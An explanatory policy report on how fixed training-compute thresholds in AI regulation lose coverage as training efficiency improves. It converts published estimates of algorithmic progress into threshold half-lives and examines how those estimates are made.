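# How fast fixed compute thresholds lose coverage as AI training becomes more efficient

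## What a compute threshold is and what it means for one to lose coverage

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law places extra duties on an AI model's developer. Depending on the law, the developer may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents or guard the model against theft. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). In the United States, an executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023).

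Both thresholds stay fixed until an official changes them, while training methods keep improving. A few years later, a developer can use a fraction of the computation to match the models that worried lawmakers, and the new model may fall below the threshold. Researchers agree that this happens, but their estimates of how fast differ by more than a factor of ten.

### What the line measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a detailed defence of such thresholds, gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres. It runs at up to 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20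 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 5,300 of these chips ten weeks. A real training run would take longer because chips run below their rated speed in practice.

Most of that work usually goes into pre-training. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a program adjusts during pre-training as the model processes an enormous body of data. Post-training covers what developers do to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning it on chosen examples or rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also counts letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers as post-training. This uses inference compute, the computation done when a model is in use. *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of existing regimes, found none that attaches a duty to inference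 compute.

Sources disagree on whether to count post-training compute. A recital of the AI Act includes it, along with the compute used to generate synthetic data. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out for three reasons. Fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, the known relationship between compute and performance was based on pre-training alone, and many downstream companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a regulator's count would never be final. They also acknowledged that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Most public estimates of training compute still cover only pre-training.

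Compute is an input to training. To measure what a model can do, researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are standardised tests such as a fixed set of exam questions or programming tasks. Claims that a new model matches an older one with a tenth of the compute nearly always refer to benchmark scores. Developers can tune a model to do well on a popular test without making it much more useful elsewhere, so these claims contain some error even before anyone calculates the efficiency gain.

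### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators want to identify the handful of models that could cause large-scale harm before the harm happens. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so they use training compute as a stand-in. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy" but argue that the alternatives are worse for the first step, deciding whom to look at.

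Anyone with a model's specifications, or with records of the hardware used to train it, can easily calculate its training compute, and even a disputed FLOP count is more definite than an assessment of risk. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the JRC, the European Commission's in-house research service, describes a method for calculating compute from each source and the difficulties that complex model designs create for both.

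Just as important, developers know roughly how much compute a large training run will use before it begins, because such runs cost millions of dollars and developers plan them carefully. A law can therefore impose duties during training, such as securing the data centre. Developers can test the model's abilities only once the model exists.

A compute threshold is also hard to evade without weakening the model. With a given model design and training method, cutting a training run short to stay below the threshold makes the model less capable, and presumably less dangerous. By contrast, a developer could evade a threshold based on test scores by training the model to do badly on the test. Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies can verify compute use without seeing a developer's secrets, and that compute tracks cost, which keeps the burden on firms that can afford it. At 2024 rental prices,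 and on assumptions they call optimistic, they estimate that the chips would cost $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, not counting staff or experiments.

Heim and Koessler also considered effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for the quality of the methods, but they advise regulators against using it for now. In principle it would keep thresholds from ageing, since a more efficient training run would count for more. But it has to be defined against some measure of performance, and researchers disagree about which one to use and when in a model's life to apply it. Outsiders would also need to see a company's proprietary methods to check the figure.

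All this supports using the threshold only as an initial filter. Crossing it would trigger notification and closer scrutiny, and the results of that scrutiny, mainly capability tests, would decide which safeguards the developer must adopt. The EU AI Act roughly follows this pattern. A company whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. That power helps when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, but only if someone notices the model, and the threshold was attractive because it didn't depend on that.

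The argument about dodging holds only for a fixed training recipe, and recipes improve. Heim and Koessler rightly treat this improvement as natural progress, distinct from circumvention, but the effect is the same for the regulator. A model that matches the capability of last year's leading model with a fifth of the compute falls below the threshold, whatever its developer intended.

### Under-inclusion and over-inclusion

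A fixed line can go wrong in two ways, and people who say that thresholds "become obsolete" often run them together.

A compute threshold is under-inclusive when it misses models that the law was meant to catch. This can happen from the start, if lawmakers set the number too high, or later, as training becomes more efficient. A threshold loses coverage when efficiency gains allow developers to reach a capability with less compute than the threshold, where it once took more. A developer can then build a model with that capability without automatically having any obligations to the regulator.

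The opposite mistake is over-inclusion, where a threshold covers models that lawmakers did not want to regulate. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in notable training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips was doubling roughly every 2.1 years. As budgets rise and chips become more plentiful, models that are ordinary for their time cross a threshold meant for the most powerful ones. Smaller firms then face duties designed for much larger ones, and the regulator has more files to read.

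The number of models above a compute threshold is a poor measure of its coverage. That number can rise every year while more models with the capability that prompted the law are trained below the threshold. For example, a company with a large budget and inefficient methods could use 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre chatbot, above the threshold, in the same month that a more skilful team reaches a worrying capability with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, below it.

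The two failures also call for opposite remedies. To keep a threshold tied to a given capability, a regulator has to lower it as methods improve. But better methods and cheaper chips also put that capability within reach of start-ups and university groups, and a lower threshold would cover them too. Heim and Koessler call this a possible regulatory dilemma, and they see reasons to lower the threshold more slowly than efficiency gains alone would suggest, or even to raise it. Society may get better at coping with a given capability, for example if defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. Closer study may also show that the models above the threshold are less dangerous than lawmakers feared. They therefore treat the pace of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how quickly a threshold needs to fall.

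How much lost coverage matters also depends on the threshold's purpose, which is less clear in the AI Act than it seems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the presumption at 10^25 FLOP as covering models whose capabilities match or exceed "those of the most advanced models". Heim and Koessler take this to mean whichever models lead at the time. On that reading, the law isn't meant to cover a model that only matches the leaders of three years ago, and growing training budgets among leading developers would be a reason to raise the threshold. Lost coverage is a problem when a regulator is worried about a particular ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, because that ability remains just as dangerous after better models exist.

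Losing coverage would be a much more serious problem under a stricter law. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers an international regime that prohibits training above a compute threshold and monitors large clusters of chips. Governments would have to lower the threshold once someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than it permits. If the compute needed kept falling, the training would move to clusters too small to monitor. He argues that if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train such a model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

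### The catch-up rate and the frontier rate

"Algorithmic progress" can refer to two different rates, and only one of them determines how fast a threshold loses coverage. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, explains the idea they share. On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, models built in one way form a rising line. A better method or better data shifts that line to the left, so each level of capability takes less compute to reach.

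A developer can use the shift to reach the same capability with less compute, or to reach a higher capability with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates these two effects separately. The same factor would describe both if the line always moved in parallel, but Ho gives reasons to doubt that it does. Some innovations seem to help large training runs far more than small ones. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, but only once the stronger one exists.

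The catch-up rate, *a*, is the factor by which the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability falls each year. If *a* is 3, a capability that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP takes 3 × 10^25 a year later and 10^25 the year after that.

The frontier rate is the factor by which better methods multiply a leading developer's effective compute each year. If it is 3, a developer that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP next year gets one as capable as 3 × 10^26 FLOP would produce with this year's methods. Forecasters care about this rate because it affects how quickly the most advanced systems will improve and what might happen if AI systems took over AI research.

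How long a threshold keeps its coverage depends on the catch-up rate. The leading laboratories spend heavily, and when their methods improve they mostly use the gain to develop new capabilities, with training compute well above the threshold, so the law still applies to them. The threshold loses coverage later, when another team reproduces an existing capability with compute below the threshold. One such team is enough, which is why the definition refers to the least compute needed and not to what developers typically use. The frontier rate still has an influence, since methods spread from the leaders to everyone else, but it is the wrong rate for calculating how long a threshold of 10^25 FLOP will hold.

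The long-used estimate of *a* is a fall of about 3 times a year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), like much policy work, takes this figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. More recent estimates are far higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates a fall of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Its forecast for the following year is about 20 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

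Part of the gap is a difference of scope, since the older study measured only pre-training and the newer one includes gains from post-training. The rest is a real disagreement, and it matters in practice. If a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, matching it a year later takes about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the older rate, which is still well above the European threshold. At 20 times a year, it takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold.

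## From a yearly efficiency rate to a threshold's half-life

A 3-fold or 20-fold yearly fall is easier to relate to a law when converted into a length of time. The conversion takes simple algebra with logarithms, and the two rates are closer together in years than they look as multiples.

### The half-life

Let F0 be the least compute that can produce some capability when it first appears, and suppose the catch-up rate *a* stays constant. After one year a developer needs F0 / *a*, after two years F0 / *a*^2, and after *t* years

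F(t) = F0 / *a*^t

To find when the requirement has fallen by some factor K, set *a*^t equal to K. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *t* × ln *a* = ln K, so

time to a K-fold fall = ln K / ln *a*

With K = 2 this is the threshold half-life, ln 2 / ln *a*. The familiar figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used the same relation to derive a median halving time of 8.4 months. That is equivalent to a fall of about 2.7 times a year, which later writers round to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, uses the conversion to compare published estimates in different units, converting 4 times a year to a halving time of 6 months and 3 times a year to about 7½ months.

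Across most of the published range, the formulas give these times:

| Fall per year (*a*) | Half-life | Time to 10 times less | Time to 100 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 20 | 2.8 months | 0.77 years | 1.5 years |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 0.56 years | 1.1 years |

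The half-life depends only on the logarithm of the rate *a*, so large differences in *a* produce smaller differences in the half-life. A rate of 60 is twenty times a rate of 3, but it shortens the half-life by a factor of less than four.

### The coverage window

Now add a threshold T. A capability that first appears at F0, above T, becomes reachable below the threshold once F0 / *a*^t has fallen to T. The factor K is then F0 / T, so

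coverage window = ln(F0 / T) / ln *a*

If a capability first appears at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the compute needed to reach it must drop by a factor of five to fall below 10^26 FLOP. That takes about 1.5 years at *a* = 3 and about 6 months at *a* = 20. Falling below 10^25 FLOP requires a factor of fifty, which takes about 3.6 years at *a* = 3 and 1.3 years at *a* = 20.

The window depends on F0 and T only through their ratio, so a capability that first appears just above the threshold is covered only briefly. If it first takes 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers it for about a month at *a* = 3 and for 12 days at *a* = 20. A law can therefore cover one capability for years and lose another almost at once, even if both first appeared in leading models. If the estimate of F0 is twice the true value, the calculated window is one half-life too long.

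MIRI applied the formula to two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months later, did better on benchmarks with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an eleventh as much. If the compute needed falls 57-fold a year (the unrounded form of MIRI's "60×"), the formula predicts that an elevenfold fall takes 7.1 months. At a 3-fold fall per year, it predicts 2.2 years. The analyst chose the pair partly because both models were near the efficiency frontier, so the comparison is more an illustration than a test.

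To cover a capability for W years, a regulator has to set the threshold no higher than F0 / *a*^W. For the 5 × 10^26 FLOP capability and three years, that is about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP if *a* is 3 and about 6 × 10^22 FLOP if *a* is 20. The lower threshold would also cover a great many models nobody is worried about, so when *a* is 20, no fixed threshold can both last three years and stay selective.

If the threshold T is multiplied by a factor *m* each year, the window becomes ln(F0 / T) / (ln *a* + ln *m*). Dividing the threshold by *a* each year makes the denominator zero, so the window never closes. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold set automatically at a tenth of the compute of the largest model to date, which would rise as the largest model grows. If the largest training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, such a threshold covers a capability that first appears in the largest model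 for about 11 months at *a* = 3. A fixed threshold starting at the same level would cover it for 2.1 years. Indexing to the largest model keeps the number of regulated models down, but coverage of any given capability ends sooner.

### Carrying the error bars through

Every published rate comes with a wide interval, which the formula converts into an interval of times. Besides Ho and colleagues and MIRI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a rate with a range, and Anson Ho gives his best guess, also with a range, in his essay for Epoch AI.

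| Source | Fall per year (range) | Time to 10 times less | At the slow end | At the fast end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 2.3 years | 4.0 years | 1.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (1 to 50) | 1.3 years | never | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 1.0 year | 3.3 years | 7 months |
| MIRI | 20 (2 to 200) | 9 months | 3.3 years | 5 months |

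The ranges are of different kinds. Ho and colleagues report a 95% statistical interval for pre-training alone, and a later recalculation with updated data, listed by Epoch AI, widened it to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. At those rates, the compute needed would take between about 7 months and 5.7 years to fall tenfold. The range in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* spans the intervals from three model families. The last two rows are personal judgements with 80% intervals, and both allow for more than pre-training. MIRI's covers only the following year, so applying it to a three-year window is an extrapolation.

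MIRI's interval of 2 to 200 is symmetrical around its central figure of 20 on a logarithmic scale, because 20 is ten times 2 and 200 is ten times 20. On a linear scale, 20 is near the bottom of the range. Yearly factors multiply, and researchers usually estimate them by fitting straight lines to the logarithm of compute, so the errors are closer to symmetrical on the logarithmic scale.

Averaging the yearly factors directly can produce nonsense. MIRI calculated a separate rate for each of twelve levels of benchmark score, but gave the top three no weight in its averages. At one level, based on a handful of models, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year. The weighted average of the yearly factors is about 3,600, almost all of it from that level. From the same data, averaging the logarithms with the same weights and converting back gives 57, the median of all twelve levels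 is 16, and averaging the fraction of compute still needed after a year gives a factor of about 20.

Even when rates are averaged on a log scale, the window at the average rate is shorter than the average window. The window depends on 1 / ln *a*, which rises steeply as *a* approaches 1, so a slow rate lengthens the window by more than an equally surprising fast rate shortens it. If a regulator thinks rates of 3 and 20 are equally likely, the time to a tenfold fall is either 2.1 years or 0.77 years, an average of 1.4. At the log-scale average rate of about 7.7, the time is only 1.1 years. The gap is larger with three equally likely rates of 2, 20 and 200, for which the average time is 1.5 years, compared with 0.77 at the middle rate.

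The longer average is not very reassuring, because most of the extra time comes from a small chance of very slow progress. If the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve that fits MIRI's interval, about 5% of the curve lies at or below *a* = 1, where the compute needed never falls, so the average window is not finite. The median window is still finite, because it is the window at the median rate.

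The probability that the threshold still covers a capability on a given date is even more useful, because a legislator can use it more easily than a single window with no odds attached. On the same bell curve, the capability that first appeared at 5 × 10^26 FLOP has roughly a one in five chance of still needing more than 10^26 after a year. For a threshold of 10^25, the chance is about 70% after one year and a little under 30% after two. These figures are only as reliable as MIRI's interval, which is a forecaster's judgement.

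If efficiency improves 200-fold a year instead of 20-fold, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold only about four months sooner. The difference matters more when a regulator updates the threshold. To cover the same capability after one year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to be lowered to 5 × 10^25 at a 2-fold yearly improvement, 5 × 10^24 at 20-fold, and 5 × 10^23 at 200-fold.

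### What the formula takes for granted

The formula treats the rate as constant. Ho and colleagues tested this for 2012 to 2023 by allowing the pace to change once, trying cutoff years between 2016 and 2020. They found a pronounced difference only for the 2017 cutoff, with faster progress afterwards, though they say their data could not rule out smaller changes. If the rate varies, the yearly factors multiply, so a 3-fold fall in one year and a 10-fold fall in the next make a 30-fold fall, the same as two years at about 5.5-fold each.

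Long extrapolations are more doubtful. Compounding Ho and colleagues' rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a saving of about 22,000 times, but they point out that nothing in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. So the hundredfold column in the first table is less reliable than the half-lives, particularly at slow rates, where it projects four or more years ahead.

The starting point, F0, is also hard to fix because progress comes in steps, one model release at a time. F0 ought to be the least compute that existing methods required on the day a capability appeared, and nobody observes that directly. The first developer to reach the capability may have used far more compute than it needed. In MIRI's data, for example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach a certain score. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute by the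 available estimates. Training methods had not improved that much in a week. Using the first developer's actual compute as F0 overstates the window, and if that developer used ten times the compute it needed, the error is 2.1 years at *a* = 3.

Capability also has to be a single quantity for "the same capability" to correspond to one amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explicitly makes this assumption, giving each model one score estimated from many benchmarks, but its results show that the assumption holds only approximately. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A smaller model could therefore match an older one on average while still lacking the ability that worried the regulator, or acquire that ability well before it matches the older model overall.

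The same work assumes that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale of compute, because it has too little data to test this. A rate measured mostly on models of around 10^24 FLOP may not hold at 10^26 FLOP. Efficiency gains may also be smaller for small training budgets, which would lengthen the later part of a window.

Finally, the most efficient developer determines when the window closes, and the estimated rate depends on which developers an analyst tracks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year when it tracks the most capable models of each period, and about 9 when it tracks those with the best training methods for their compute. The second rate is closer to what a threshold calculation needs, and it shortens the time for a tenfold fall from 1.3 years to just over one.

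For most developers the date comes later. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe an "access effect", in which a capability reaches the biggest spenders first, then companies with moderate budgets, and finally individuals and academic groups. They first assume that every developer benefits equally from better methods, then drop the assumption because leading companies had largely stopped publishing their methods, which now spread through leaks, independent rediscovery and staff changing employers. If a typical developer needs five times as much compute as the best one, it gets below the threshold ln 5 / ln *a* years later, which is about 1.5 years at *a* = 3 and 6 months at *a* = 20. Until then, only a few skilled teams could train such a model below the threshold, and a regulator might find them by other means.

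Pilz and colleagues also note that people can obtain a capability without training anything, if a developer publishes a model's parameters or someone steals them. The coverage window doesn't measure this, because the original model stays above the threshold and its developer still has its legal duties, while anyone with a copy has the capability immediately.

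## Estimating the rate with statistical models of compute and performance

Researchers estimate the catch-up rate from data on existing models. In one approach, they fit an equation that links a model's performance to its training compute and release date. They use the fitted coefficients to calculate how much less compute a model needs to reach the same performance after a year of better methods.

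The statistical approach grew out of a simpler one. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) started from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The five best guesses of their version included the right label for 79.1% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. They trained later designs to the same accuracy and counted the FLOP each one used. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less than AlexNet, which is a halving every 16 months, or a fall of about 1.7 times a year. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images, and stopping there would have cut the gain from 44 times to 30. The choice of target accuracy affects the estimate much more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated a halving time of 7.7 months for models that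 had to get 60% of images right at the first guess, and 0.67 months at 88%, which would mean a 250,000-fold fall every year. Early designs might need almost any amount of compute to reach 88%, so any new design that reaches it appears to save an enormous amount.

### Separating compute from methods

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target by fitting one equation to many published image classifiers at once. Stripped of its details, an equation of this kind reads

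performance = constant + c × ln(compute) + d × (years elapsed)

Here c is what extra compute buys when methods stay the same, and d is what a year of better methods buys when compute stays the same. A developer who only wants to match last year's performance can let ln(compute) fall by d / c, so

*a* = e^(d / c)

The full equation in Erdil and Besiroglu has separate S-shaped terms for compute and for data. It gave a halving time of about nine months for the compute needed to reach a given performance, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 months. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with an interval of 1.4 to 10.

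The values of c and d are hard to estimate separately because most later models have both more compute and better methods. An equation with a large c and a small d can therefore fit the data almost as well as the reverse. The rate depends on the ratio of c to d, so it can differ greatly between equations that fit about equally well.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied the approach to language models. They measured performance by how well a model predicts the next piece of text in two collections of Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection. The prediction error, called the loss and written L, falls as a model improves. They gathered data on over 400 models, testing 25 themselves and taking the rest from about 200 papers. Around 231 of these had all the values the equation needed, namely the loss, publication date, number of parameters and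 amount of training text.

They built on a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, and dropped a constant term that their data could not pin down:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The first term is the error from too small a model, and the second is the error from too little text. To account for better methods, the researchers multiply N and D by factors that grow exponentially with time, as if each year's models were larger and trained on more text than they actually were. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of the two factors add up to the rate at which better methods increase effective compute.

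The fitted coefficients give yearly growth, in natural logarithms, of about 0.06 for parameters and 0.90 for data. The sum is 0.96, and e^0.96 is about 2.6, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.6 a year. This is close to the published median of 2.7 (a halving every 8.4 months).

The estimate of the total saving is more reliable than the separate yearly rates for parameters and data, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from zero. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to random resamplings of the data, a higher rate for parameters came with a lower rate for data, and the two together stayed positive about 95% of the time. The fit therefore supports a saving in compute but doesn't show where it came from. It also can't separate the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text, so the estimate includes both.

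The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. The version they chose predicted well, with an R² of about 0.91 (1 would be perfect), but so did others. Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, very close to the main result, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. That interval is equivalent to efficiency gains of 1.6 to 256 times a year. The narrower interval usually quoted for this work, 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, assumes that the chosen equation is correct.

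Epoch AI lists a later recalculation in which the upper bound of that interval rises tenfold, to a factor of 64 per year, while the central estimate and lower bound barely change. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, also found a bug in the original code, but fixing it made little difference.

About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, so the European threshold is a thousand times higher than the top of that range. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) give reason to doubt that the estimated rate applies to training runs that large. The equation also assumes steady progress, but some progress came in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, improved performance as much as using about 7 times more compute (95% interval 3.3 to 46), or nearly two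 years of average progress.

Newer models may also have had an easier test, because models gradually came to take in more preceding text, which makes the next piece easier to predict. By a rough calculation in the same work, the yearly reduction in loss from this could be 10 to 60% as large as the reduction from all algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues reasonably count the ability to handle long texts as progress, but a regulator worried about some other ability would want to know how much of the measured gain came from longer texts.

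### Using model families to find the slope

Predicting Wikipedia text is very different from the abilities that thresholds are meant to track. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead uses a single capability score, estimated from 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. An AI model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases, and is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting is at 2.65.

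The equation for algorithmic progress is then

C = k ln F + b

where C is the capability score, F is training compute in FLOP, k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. The calculation estimates k and b in separate steps, which is its main advantage over fitting everything at once.

The analysis estimates k from models that a single developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Within such a family, b is constant, so a plot of C against ln F should be a straight line with slope k. Three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average slope was 0.168, so multiplying compute by ten adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39, to the capability score.

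With k known, b = C − k ln F gives b for every other model. The analysis excludes distilled models because their own training compute understates what went into making them. Among models that led in capability when they were released, b rose by 0.297 a year.

The last step holds capability fixed. If b rises by 0.297 and C stays the same, k ln F has to fall by 0.297, so ln F falls by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77. The compute itself therefore falls by

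e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

The weak point is k, which rests on twelve models from one company. A different k changes the answer twice. A smaller k means that the growth in compute explains less of the improvement, so more of it goes into b, and the calculation then divides that larger b by the smaller k. Rearranging the equation makes the effect clearer. If the leading models' capability rises by g a year while their compute grows by a factor of G, b rises by g − k ln G, and so

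*a* = e^(g / k) / G

The same work found that the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 a year. If their compute grew fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler report for notable training runs, then k = 0.20 gives a rate of about 4, k = 0.168 gives 6.6, and k = 0.12 gives 24. These are close to the rates in the first three rows below, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports when it uses one family at a time. The last two rows come from alternative fits that ignore families and use all the models.

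| Models used to find k | k | Yearly rise in b | Fall in compute per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) |
| All models, fitting compute alone | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5) |
| All models, fitting compute and date together | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20 (7 to 40) |

(The rows don't multiply out exactly because the published coefficients are rounded. The k in the last row follows from the other two figures.)

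The all-model fits have known faults. When the equation leaves out the release date, it attributes to compute the effects of everything that improved alongside it, which makes k too high and the rate too low. Including the date brings back the original difficulty of separating its effect from that of compute, since the two rose together. The intervals of 1.1 to 6.5 and 7 to 40 do not overlap, although the two fits draw on the same collection of models. Each interval covers only the random error within one method, so it badly understates how uncertain the rate is.

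The analysis includes LLaMA 3.1 in the average, with some suspicion, because nobody could find a good reason to exclude it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) suggests a possible reason. Meta trained the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on the same body of text, so the bigger models had less text per parameter. They were probably further from the best balance of size and data, so the extra compute improved performance less than it should have. That would flatten the slope and inflate the estimated rate. Nobody has checked whether this explains the low k in the table, but it is a reason to trust LLaMA 3.1's figure of 20 less than the 4 and 5 from the older families.

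Whitfill and colleagues also made their own estimate, using time horizons instead of benchmark scores. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, they plotted the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of compute. One common slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, with an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for the imbalance between model size and training data. Most of the Qwen time horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and the direct measurements for Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones.

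Combining the slope with a theoretical model of how compute and algorithms grow gives a fall by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Epoch AI lists the result as 3, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40. So an estimate that relies partly on LLaMA 3.1 can still come out near the old figure of 3. This gives some support to a single-digit rate, but the upper limit of 40 does not rule out much faster progress.

### When some laboratories have better methods

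All these equations treat the state of the art as improving over time. Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is untrue. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the result, because laboratories choose how much compute to use partly according to how good their methods are, and the data don't fully capture that quality.

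If the best-funded laboratories also have the best methods, the models with the most compute in any one year do better partly because of those methods. The equation doesn't include this difference in methods, so its effect is counted as an effect of compute. This makes c too high and d / c too low, and the estimated rate is slower than the true one. The bias goes the other way if laboratories with unusually efficient recipes commonly reach their goals with small training runs and stop there. Small runs then look surprisingly good, compute seems to matter less than it does, and the estimated rate is too fast.

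It is hard to say which pattern dominates. Rich laboratories can hire better researchers and run more experiments, which points to the first. Chip shortages push other teams to economise, which points to the second. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, writes in an essay for Epoch AI that efficiency growth might be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated, and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". A halving time nine times longer would be 6.3 years instead of 8.4 months, and a tenfold fall in the compute needed would take about 21 years. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then lose little coverage to efficiency gains over the life of most laws. That is an extreme case, and more recent examples of small models overtaking much larger predecessors make it hard to believe for the past few years. But it shows that the original interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months left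 out much of the uncertainty.

Estimating k within model families removes only part of the problem, by ensuring that the models compared come from the same laboratory. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes a slope measured on Meta's models and applies it to models from OpenAI, Google and others, whose methods may turn extra compute into capability at a different rate. It then compares b across whichever companies led at each date. If the lead passes from a company with ordinary methods to one that already had better methods, the comparison counts the existing difference between them as progress over that period.

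An equation fitted to all models describes roughly the average laboratory, but the most efficient laboratory determines when coverage ends. If the best laboratory stays a fixed multiple ahead of the average, the fitted rate is still right, but the estimated time until coverage ends is too long because it starts from too high a compute figure. If the best laboratory is pulling away, the fitted rate is also too slow.

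### What happens after pre-training

Ho and colleagues measured efficiency gains in pre-training alone, but the newer estimates unintentionally include some gains from post-training. They use capability scores from finished models, which benefit from post-training, while their compute figures mostly cover pre-training because companies publish so little about the rest. Some of the measured saving may therefore be compute that developers moved to stages the figures leave out.

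The effect of mixing pre-training and post-training was probably small while post-training used little compute, but it has grown since late 2024. In the data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, every model that set a new capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. If a law counts only pre-training compute, mixing the stages does little harm, because the law leaves out the same compute as the estimates. If a law also counts post-training, as the recital to the AI Act proposes, the estimates are likely to overstate how fast models fall below the threshold.

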